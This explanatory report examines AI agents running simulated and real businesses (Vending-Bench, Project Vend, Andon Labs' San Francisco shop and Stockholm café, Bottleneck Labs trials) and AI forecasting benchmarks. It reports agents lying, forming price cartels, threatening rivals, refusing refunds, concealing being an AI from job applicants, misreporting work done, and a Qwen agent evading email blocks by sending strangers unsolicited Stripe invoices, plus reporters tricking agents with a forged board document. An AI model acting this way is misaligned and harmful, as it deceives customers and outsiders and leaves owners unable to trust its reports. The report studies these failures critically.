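In Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark from the company Andon Labs, an agent has the smaller job of running a simulated vending machine for a year. It orders stock, sets prices and bargains with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. It also has to deal with failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. A single lucky run therefore affects the score less than it does in CEO-Bench.

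Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on average. Its balance rose fairly steadily once it found products that sold and suppliers it could use, because a vending machine earns back its costs within days. That makes it easier to run than NovaMind, where an agent has to keep investing through long periods of losses.

Newer models haven't always earned more. Gizmodo, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well, that Opus 4.8 did worse, and that Opus 5 then made more money than any other model Andon Labs had tested. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in its simulation, about 11 times Fable 5's average, but that figure isn't based on a person's actual result.

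Opus 5 made its money partly by cheating. Andon Labs says the model lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Cartels are possible in Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version in which several agents run vending machines in the same place and can write to each other. If they all agree to charge more for a can of cola, they make more money at the simulated customers' expense.

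The instructions encouraged this behaviour by telling agents to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. A model that follows such an instruction literally may behave quite differently under ordinary instructions, or where it has reason to think real people would suffer. The cartels are therefore weak evidence of how Opus 5 would run a real shop, and better evidence of what makes money in a simulation with no police or courts. But owners of real companies also tell managers to maximise profit, and rely on them to know which methods are unacceptable.

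Vending-Bench also has a technical weakness. A language model plays the suppliers, and an agent can sometimes talk it into a deal that no real supplier would accept. Chen and colleagues used fixed formulas for NovaMind's customers partly to prevent this. The formulas stop agents from winning customers over with empty promises, but they also leave customers unable to respond to good arguments.

### What a simulator can show

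Running a simulated company is a checkable task, because a program calculates the final cash balance. An agent might therefore succeed in the simulator only because the simulator's designers left out the hard parts of running a real company.

Much is missing from NovaMind. There are no employees, no board, no regulators and no investors to win over. The product is a single number for quality, because Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to judge a proposal for a different kind of product. The agent improves the number by spending money, and each day's gain is

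$$\Delta b = \beta \log\left(1 + \frac{x}{\chi}\right)$$

where $x$ is the day's spending and $\beta$ and $\chi$ are constants. For work aimed at one group of customers, $\chi$ is $5,000. Spending $10,000 a day instead of $5,000 therefore buys about 58% more improvement, every time. In a real company, doubling the budget might buy nothing, because the engineers are building the wrong thing or because the best of them has just resigned.

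Chen and colleagues introduce their test with the story of Steve Jobs in 1997, when Apple was close to bankruptcy. He drew a grid of four boxes, for consumer and professional desktops and portables, and cut every product that didn't fit. An agent at NovaMind can copy part of this by concentrating on a few groups of customers, as the fixed rule did. But it can't decide what the company should make, and it doesn't have to persuade the people whose projects it has cancelled.

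The score also leaves out everything except cash. In its best June run, Opus 4.8 had no customers left by the middle of the simulation and spent the rest of the time cutting costs and conserving cash. It still scored higher than GPT-5.5, which kept its customers to the end, by $27.8 million to $21.3 million. Most owners would rather have had GPT-5.5's company because it was still in business.

Failure in a simulator seems more informative than success, and it is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that an agent couldn't run a real company. The simulator leaves out the staff, the law and the investors, and it is hard to see how an agent that fails without them could manage with them. But experienced employees at a real company also warn a new chief executive about bad ideas, and an agent running NovaMind has nobody to ask. The simulator's customers also follow formulas that its designers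 made up, so knowledge of real customers could mislead an agent. An experienced human might go bankrupt there too, and until one tries it, the agents' failures are hard to interpret.

### Practice companies

Developers could also use simulators like these to train AI, so people who expect AI to become good at management can argue that the central weakness is an advantage. Opus 4.8's best run in June cost $213 in model usage fees, so 1,000 runs at that price would cost about $213,000, which is very little for a large AI company.

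The training would be harder than it is for mathematics. Opus 4.8 took about 11 turns a week, or about 770 over the simulation, but received only one score, at the end. If an agent set its prices badly but got lucky with its research, the training would reinforce the bad pricing along with everything else it did. Such accidents average out over enough runs. Developers could speed up the training by scoring the cash every week, but that would penalise the early spending that made Fable 5's best run profitable. They would also need to score more than cash, or an agent trained in a market with no law would learn that cartels are profitable.

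If developers train on simulators like these, scores will probably rise quickly, as they have on other checkable tasks. To check that an agent had learned more than Chen and colleagues' formulas, researchers could test it in a simulator with different rules. In *YC-Bench*, for example, an agent runs an AI startup for one to three years, managing employees and choosing which jobs to accept as it builds a reputation in four fields. If training at NovaMind also raised an agent's score in *YC-Bench*, the agent would have learned something that was true in both companies.

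## How AI agents do at running real businesses

Running a real business involves much that NovaMind leaves out, such as staff, suppliers and officials. Since early 2025, a few companies have put AI agents in charge of shops, a café and small online businesses. The agents have done much of the daily work, including hiring and applying for permits. But only one business, a group of small shops inside Anthropic's offices, came to make money fairly regularly. The others attracted few customers or none.

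Andon Labs, which built Vending-Bench, helped run most of these trials. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase of the office shop, and a second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the next. In 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Bottleneck Labs, a separate company, gave agents a few hundred dollars each and up to three days to make money online.

| Business | Model | Starting money | Time | What people still did | Result |
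|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | About a month | Supplied the goods and filled the shelves | Lost money |
| Office shops, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | – | Several months | Delivered goods, checked purchases, rescued the agent from bad deals | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| San Francisco shop | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000 | Since April 2026 | Employed the staff, approved large purchases | $60,000 left in September, no profit |
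| Stockholm café | Google's Gemini | About $21,000 | Since April 2026 | Made and served the coffee | Under 10 purchases on most days by November |
| Existing iPhone app | GPT-5.6 Sol | $350 | 24 hours | Built the app beforehand | No new revenue, $250.50 left |
| Seven online start-ups | Seven leading models | $300 each | Up to 72 hours | Set up the accounts, stopped two agents | No revenue, $1,740 of $2,100 left |

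### The office shop

The first shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose and priced the goods and talked to customers through Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs to have the shelves restocked. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent. This phase lasted about a month, according to Particle's *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures*.

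Claudius quickly found suppliers, including two for a Dutch chocolate milk that an employee wanted. It was much worse at making business decisions. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind, though the six-pack costs $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and charged $3 for Coke Zero that employees could get for free from the staff fridge next to it. One employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

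For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent, Claudius, better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, look up customer records and collect payment before ordering. It also had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request. Its quotes became more realistic, with higher prices and longer waits, and Anthropic counts this requirement among the most useful changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, even as the business grew to four machines in three cities.

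It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from better models. The tools and instructions also changed, and customers had begun to tire of pushing for discounts. Claudius also had an unusually easy market. Anthropic's employees told it what they wanted to buy, so it never had to find customers or work out how to reach them.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and it refused more than 100. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the business may have made money in spite of Seymour. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of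 the same weaknesses, and a company that relied on an AI board to control an AI chief executive could have the same problem.

Both agents were also naive about the law. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Few human shopkeepers would know about that law. But Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, which most shopkeepers would know is well below California's minimum wage.

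Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to trick the agents. The newspaper's account, as quoted on the forum Hacker News, describes a forged document in which the company's board suspended Seymour's powers and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed the news to Seymour, which eventually accepted it, and everything became free. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Ordinary customers would rarely go to so much trouble for a free snack, but the head of a large company deals with people who could gain millions through deception.

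### A shop and a café that need customers

Andon Labs had an AI agent run a store in San Francisco that has to attract customers from the street. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon's founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent, Luna, $100,000 and a company credit card. Luna designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, and chose the stock. It also found decorators online, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review.

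Petersson exaggerated when he described his company's businesses as having no human decision-makers. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs staff approve significant purchases, handle personnel matters, and make sure employees still get paid if Luna cancels a shift. Luna makes many other decisions without them. A post under its name, *On Running a Real Business*, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell artists' work, and changes to the staff schedule.

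Luna hired its two employees by advertising online and interviewing applicants by phone or with its camera off. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, which summarises Andon Labs' own account, reports that Luna didn't tell applicants it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring. When one applicant remarked that she couldn't see Luna's face, it replied that it was an AI and didn't have one. Luna also scheduled too few people for the busy weekend hours, and changed this only after a discussion with the team.

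The stock was the most visible problem. A *New York Times* reporter who visited in April found two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). The shop had no sign outside and no price tags, and by then it had made only $2,000 in sales. Backlund said Luna could do each task individually, but "maybe there's something more strategic" that it needed to make a profit, according to *When an AI agent opens a new store*.

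He said this when the shop had been open for only a couple of weeks, but his remark has held up well. When a reporter from the news site SFGate visited on a sunny weekday afternoon in September, the stock was still a jumble and there were no other customers. Each order for candles or board games may have been competent, but apparently nobody had decided who in the neighbourhood would come to the shop, or why.

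Luna's financial forecasts were poor too. It expected to make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, put the loss so far at about $13,000. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. If that figure referred to sales, and the goods cost half their selling price, a month's trading would leave $7,500, which would cover the rent but not the wages.

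By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. Rent alone would account for nearly all of that drop, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI model. So Andon Labs probably paid for some of the wages or computing separately, and the loss was probably larger than $40,000.

The Stockholm café started better. Its agent, Mona, opened it on April 18, according to Business Today's *Meet Mona, the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026). PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona drew up a list of urgent tasks from the lease, advertised jobs within days, rejected applicants who didn't know enough about coffee, and hired two baristas. It sold one customer 300 coffees in advance for $952, and charged a start-up $317 to name a pastry after the company for three months. Sales in the first 14 days came to just over $4,000. If that total includes both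 deals, they made up nearly a third of it, and everything else brought in about $200 a day.

Mona was much worse at ordering supplies. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 6,000 napkins, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones.

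Mona also took up the time of people who had never agreed to take part. It sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct an order. It also sent the police a sketch of its planned outdoor seating without having seen the street, and they returned it for revision. Willison thinks a human should approve any action that affects outsiders. The café's accounts don't include the time those people lose, so they understate the resources the agent uses.

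In May, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reported that the café had made $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. Much of the money had gone on one-time costs, so the café still had a chance to recover, but it hadn't done so by November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many of those days, the fees for running the model matched or exceeded sales. Even 10 purchases at $8 each would bring in $80, far too little to pay a barista for the day.

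### A few days to make money

The agents in the Bottleneck Labs trials had much less time and behaved much worse. In the first trial, described in *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to grow the business of GutCheck, an iPhone app with 61 users. It began sensibly by checking the cash, users and subscriptions. It found parts of the app to improve but decided that finding users mattered more. Anti-bot defences then kept it from posting on Reddit, and login errors delayed its advertising.

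As the deadline approached, the agent spent $99.50 to have 50 paid testers try the app, and encouraged them to buy it. It also changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made the app free. It finished with five more users and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs was partly to blame, because the system that issued payment cards was broken and the company hadn't tested it properly.

In the second trial, reported in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents started businesses from nothing. Each got a computer, a bank account, an email address and instructions to make as much money as possible. Together they sent 2,797 emails, which helped bring in at most 11 genuine visitors, none of whom became customers. An agent running xAI's Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from public forum threads and offered to rewrite their CVs. One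 recipient complained of getting about three emails a day.

An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sold reviews of computer code. When email services blocked its messages, it sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 through the payment company Stripe, because Stripe's own emails would still get through. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive, but decided the invoices were legitimate because the recipients had already received a free review. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all the invoices and stopped both agents.

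A person with $300 and no reputation might well earn nothing in three days either. An instruction to make money "starting now" also encourages haste, and agents that knew they had a year might have tried to earn people's trust. Bottleneck Labs benefits commercially from attention to its trials, and false invoices attract more attention than a quiet failure would. But it published the agents' full records, so others can check its account. The trials are weak evidence about whether AI can build a business, but much better evidence about what some agents will do when honest methods aren't working.

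### Five kinds of failure

These agents failed for several different reasons, and some of the problems look much easier to fix than others.

| Kind of failure | Example | Improvement so far |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts about the physical world | Buying eggs for a café with no stove | Little |
| Weak memory | Bringing back discounts days after ending them | Clear for prices and customer records, less so elsewhere |
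| Yielding to pressure | Accepting a forged board document | Probably some |
| Dishonesty | Billing strangers for work they never ordered | None visible in these trials |
| Poor strategy | Filling a shop with goods that few people want | Little outside the office shops |

The agents lacked facts partly because of limits on what they could see. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a loose coaster in photos of the shop floor, and asked a clerk to remove it. These mistakes support Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will have trouble with the unwritten knowledge inside organisations. But much of the missing knowledge was very simple. An agent could have avoided ordering the eggs by first asking the baristas what equipment they had.

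The office shop's records and checklists helped it avoid selling at a loss, but memory is still a problem with a newer model. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training. Finally, Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

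Agents may now be harder to trick. Before a *Fortune* business conference in June 2026, about 25 of the magazine's journalists tested Vendo, a newer Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for the event. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Vendo refused requests for firearms and marijuana and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. Seymour, by contrast, was fooled by the forged board document. However, Claudius had also refused dangerous goods in the first phase, while giving discounts to almost anyone who asked. Refusing forbidden requests may be easier for these models than disappointing a friendly customer.

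Vendo also lost track of several orders when dozens of requests came in at once. It recorded purchases it hadn't made, then rushed to order everything the night before the conference. Petersson said that it is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel. The supplies arrived in time, but this weakness matters more than a few late orders suggest, because a chief executive's work consists largely of parallel problems.

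Some of the agents' false statements look like confusion. In the first phase, Claudius made up a payment account and told customers to send money to it, which gained it nothing. It also claimed for a while to be a person in a blue blazer. By contrast, Luna withheld that it was an AI because it expected an advantage, and the Qwen agent justified sending invoices that it had recognised might be too aggressive. Better memory might prevent confused statements, but it would not stop an agent from misleading people when it expects to benefit.

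False reports are a particular problem for managers. At HurumoAI, a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed with AI agents in 2025, the agents managed a human intern badly and reported progress on work they hadn't done. An owner who receives such reports can't tell whether the business is in trouble, and an agent that relies on another agent's false reports may make a series of bad decisions that seem justified.

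Outside the office shops, agents have improved least at strategy. Customers at the office shops came with requests, while the agents running the other shop, the café and the online start-ups had to find customers and give them a reason to buy. These agents could carry out most of the steps in a plan, even difficult ones such as hiring staff, but they seldom had a good plan. This agrees with Sako's view that strategists must first decide what problem the company has. The office customers had largely done that for Claudius.

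More capable models may do better. Luna runs on Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind Anthropic's best model, and none of these companies trained a model specifically to run a business. At the *Fortune* conference, Petersson said that AI is ready to run a vending business now, and could be ready for something like Walmart in about two years and health care in about five. He has a commercial reason to be optimistic, because his company has begun offering Pion, a system for handing businesses over to AI agents. Results from the office shops give some support to his claim about vending, but nothing in the San Francisco shop or the café yet supports his estimate for Walmart.

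### How would people have done?

Many human-run businesses fail too. About a fifth of new American businesses close within a year and about half within five, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) rightly points out that shops rarely make a profit in their first months. Five months of losses wouldn't prove that a human shopkeeper was incompetent.

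Even a closure would be weak evidence. Suppose an AI manager doubled the risk of closing in the first year, from 20% to 40%. Seeing one AI-run shop close would then only double the odds that AI managers are worse than people. Survival would also mean little, because Andon Labs can keep its businesses open for research however much they lose. So the details of what the agents did, such as the eggs and the forgotten policy, are more informative than whether one shop survives.

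The agents also worked under odd conditions. Newspapers and television around the world reported on the shop and the café. Ordinary cafés don't get that kind of advertising, so the few purchases in November look worse. But the San Francisco customers had to pick up a phone and buy from Luna even when a clerk was standing at the counter. When the SFGate reporter asked for an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), the employee in charge of the shop floor says, "We're not pushing sales." An experienced human manager might have lost money under those rules too.

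None of these trials included a human manager running a business with the same budget, premises and rules, so nobody can say how much of the loss the AI caused. A business that already has customers would also test management more fairly than an empty shop, and a company called Skyfall plans to put an AI in charge of a firm it acquires. The clerk in San Francisco who has worked under the AI Luna calls it a "decent manager" and likes its flexibility about time off. But he also says it is almost as if he runs the store himself while the AI has a checklist.

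## Judgement when the outcome comes late: forecasts, strategy and business advice

Forecasting is the best available middle ground between checkable tasks and open-ended roles. No program can check in advance whether a government will fall before December, so forecasters have to weigh incomplete and conflicting evidence, much as an executive does. Once December arrives, the outcome is known and researchers can score the forecasts. AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. In one test, the best models also beat managers and investors at predicting which new products would attract money. It is much less clear whether AI can work out what to do.

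### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster's Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome over many questions. Lower is better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table compares two invented forecasters.

| Event | Happened? | Cautious forecaster | Squared gap | Bold forecaster | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank cuts rates | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
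| Minister resigns | No | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Merger goes through | No | 60% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Brier score | | | 0.18 | | 0.27 |

The bold forecaster was closer on two of the three questions but lost because of one confident mistake. If the merger had gone through, that forecaster would have won easily, with a score of 0.005 against 0.11.

Luck still matters in longer contests. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that a forecaster whose forecasts contain a lot of random error would beat a perfect forecaster in 24% of 50-question contests.

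### AI against the best human forecasters

In February, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting website, projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters, called Pros, by the middle of 2027. Results from its own contests suggest that AI is already about level with the Pros. In these contests, ten Pros and the ten best bots answer the same questions, and each group's forecasts are combined into one. A bot is usually one or more language models connected to software that searches the news.

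The spring 2026 contest had 173 bots and 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. On a yes/no question, the bots' score is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}\right)$$

where each $p$ is the probability that team gave to what actually happened. If the bots said 60% and the Pros 75%, and the event happened, the bots would score about −22.

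In the second quarter of 2025 the bots clearly lost to the Pros, with an average score of −20.0. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the summer. The Pros' lead was not statistically significant in either 2026 contest. The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The best people are still ahead individually. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

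Superforecasters are the most accurate human forecasters. In one 2015 study, they could predict events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days away. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. Its *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave superforecasters a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model in the sample. AI was improving by about 0.016 a year, so the gap would close in about 15 months at that rate.

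By July 2026, the best AI systems had apparently matched superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from the start-up Cassi AI highest. The one-sided p-value for the difference between this system and the superforecasters was 0.41, meaning that a difference at least that large would arise by chance 41% of the time if they were equally good. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

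ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. A program generates the dataset questions from records such as share prices, which favours a machine that can look up a lot of data. The market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more of them need judgement about unusual events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions too, but only 57 of these count towards the superforecasters' score, compared with 521 dataset questions.

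Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputes the result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly working alone, although teams usually do better. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set was. On questions where GPT-4.5 was given market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, so it was mostly repeating the market. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that with so many AI entries, one would eventually pass the human score by chance.

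The company has a commercial interest, but these objections are reasonable. They matter less for the Metaculus contests, where the Pros were current, worked on the same questions as the bots and kept their forecasts hidden. Since the two sources agree, parity on short-term questions is fairly well established.

The best-known AI victory is weaker evidence. An AI won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, which ended on September 5, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars. AI agents held five of the top ten places while the Cup was still running, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*. But with so many entrants, the winner was probably lucky as well as good, and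 the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. Metaculus usually shows the crowd's forecast some time after a question opens, so the bots could probably see human forecasts for part of the contest.

### Is there room above the best humans?

So far, AI has caught up with trained forecasters without clearly passing them, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that it won't meaningfully outperform them. The bots' score on Metaculus rose by almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, and then by only one. Scores would level off like this if the bots were reaching a limit. But the spring score could easily be off by three or four points in either direction, so another season or two might show the bots moving ahead.

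Top forecasters now use AI for research, while the 2024 superforecasters had much weaker tools. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim was about people with simple tools, so the old human baseline that Good Judgment criticises is partly an advantage for testing that claim.

Betting profits could show that AI forecasts better than the crowd. A developer of the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That is almost 16 doublings, and a gambler with no skill who kept betting everything at even odds would win 16 times in a row about once in 65,000 attempts. Millions of people use these markets, so luck alone could produce a few such fortunes. Another start-up, FutureSearch, made 6% on $100,000 between June and September, but that record is too short to rule out luck.

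Good Judgment prefers a test by the *Financial Times* on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market, partly because it relied on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters stayed at 100% that a cut was coming, while the AI at one point dropped below 90%. The cut came, but forecasting 100% instead of 90% improved their Brier score by only 0.01, and would have worsened it by 0.19 if there had been no cut. A forecast of 100% is better than one of 90% only if the true chance is above 95%, and one correct forecast isn't enough to show that it was.

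AI forecasts that are only as accurate as human ones could still change how organisations make decisions. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A company could therefore afford forecasts for hundreds of small decisions that nobody would have hired a forecaster to study.

### Research in place of judgement

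The forecaster who writes Telling the Future works with Preseen. A year earlier, he had doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters. He still thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than a person's, but he now thinks judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to believe, because people often rely on it when a proper analysis would take too long. He writes that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels.

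If he is right, skill at checkable work can carry over to forecasting even if the model's intuition doesn't improve, because finding a document and calculating a historical average are fairly easy to check. Claude Opus 4.8 did something similar at NovaMind when it wrote a program to forecast the company's cash. This approach works less well when the important facts aren't written down, such as whether two directors trust each other.

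Developers can also turn forecasting into a checkable task. They give a model only the information available before some past event, score its forecast, change the instructions and try again, as often as they like. People can't practise this way on events whose outcomes they already know. Some of AI's success may therefore come from practice at forecasting rather than at mathematics or code. However, general models don't seem far behind the specialised systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, puts ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

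### Picking winners on Kickstarter

Choosing between investments is closer to an executive's work than predicting car deliveries. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested whether AI could predict which new ventures would raise the most money on Kickstarter, where the public pays for products in advance. Csaszar also argued, against Felin, that AI can do strategy if researchers make strategy verifiable.

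The team took 30 American technology projects that were still raising money, so that no model could have learned the results in training. An AI summarised each project in about 500 words, leaving out the product's name and the money raised so far. Each language model then compared every pair of projects twice, with the order reversed the second time, making 870 comparisons per model. The projects were ranked by their number of wins. The team published all the predictions before the results came in.

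The team recruited 346 managers online. Each made three comparisons, and all the comparisons together produced one ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects, working on paper and on camera, without any technology.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual ranking | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
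| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Crowd of managers | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |

The last column divides the money raised by the five projects a forecaster ranked highest by the money raised by the five most successful projects. This ratio depends heavily on one project. According to the paper, the five most successful raised about $1.17 million in total, of which the biggest raised about $482,000. Anyone who left that one out could score no higher than about 59%. The managers' 85% may therefore mean only that they spotted the obvious winner.

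The evidence that the best model beats good human investors is weaker than the table suggests. The difference between Gemini and the best investor has a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Csaszar and colleagues also compared the best of about 20 models with the best of only three investors, which favours the models. Each investor ranked 30 projects in one sitting, while each model analysed 870 pairs separately. But several models did better than every human, and most of them did well again on a second set of 26 projects, which had no human forecasters.

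The tournament also offers some evidence on whether coding skill carries over to forecasting. Across 19 models, scores on a coding test explained 9% of the differences in forecasting accuracy, which could easily be chance. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, explained 32%. Csaszar and colleagues conclude that foresight depends more on reasoning across subjects than on programming. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just 19 models and many were closely related. The exam's questions also have definite answers, so if the conclusion is right, some checkable skills are a better sign of business judgement than others.

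AI is better suited to predicting the outcomes of Kickstarter projects than to making most strategic decisions. Each project came with a clear summary, and strangers decided its outcome within weeks. A model choosing which company to buy would also have to predict whether the buyer's managers could run that company afterwards.

### Advice to people who run businesses

Good predictions don't necessarily make good advice. In the best-known trial, Otis and colleagues randomly chose which small-business owners in Kenya would get an AI adviser, then compared how the businesses did. On average the adviser made no difference, because businesses that had been doing well did better with it and those that had been doing badly did worse. The trial is now mostly of historical interest, since the adviser used GPT-4, a model from 2023.

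One possible explanation is that the adviser gave everyone a mix of good and bad ideas, and the stronger owners were better at choosing among them. In that case, the adviser added to the owners' judgement but couldn't replace it. A better model might give fewer bad ideas, which should help the weaker owners most, but the remaining bad ideas might be more convincing.

Csaszar and colleagues cite two newer experiments on AI advice, from 2026. Kanis and colleagues found that using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic problem, but didn't necessarily make their predictions more accurate, especially when time was short. Camuffo and colleagues found that the tool's design affects whether people examine its advice or simply accept it. As Csaszar and colleagues describe them, both experiments are about how people think and predict, so they don't show whether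 newer models would raise a real company's profits.

It is also unclear how much a human should intervene. In the Kickstarter tournament, combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. But the investor had read the same summaries as the model, and so could add a second opinion but no new information. A shopkeeper in Nairobi, by contrast, knows which customers pay late and what the shop next door charges. An AI adviser that overrode her would lose that information unless it had first asked her for it.

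### What forecasting contests leave out

Contest organisers choose the questions, but an executive has to notice that a question needs asking, which Sako considers a central part of strategy. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says the most advanced systems can now formulate their own questions. He sells such a system, and it is harder to score whether its questions are the important ones than whether its answers are right.

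The nearest evidence comes from science. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an experiment in which AI agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 pieces of research in 12 weeks. Two AI judges compared 202 of them with recent human papers, without knowing which were which. They scored the agents' work higher for experimental rigour (9.02 out of 10 against 7.00), but the human papers higher for novelty (7.45 against 7.05) and significance (7.34 against 7.04). The agents often chose familiar topics or small variations on existing tests, even though people had already set the general direction. The human lead is small and the judges were AI models, but Kirgis and colleagues also saw strong technical work on poorly chosen problems.

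Decisions also need conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to sales if a manager raises the price and if she doesn't. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions about a year ago and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Experts at the institute think it has improved but still trails superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* reports that Cassi disagrees and says it already sells conditional forecasts to institutions. Customers can check only half of such a forecast, because once the manager raises the price, nobody finds out what would have happened if she hadn't.

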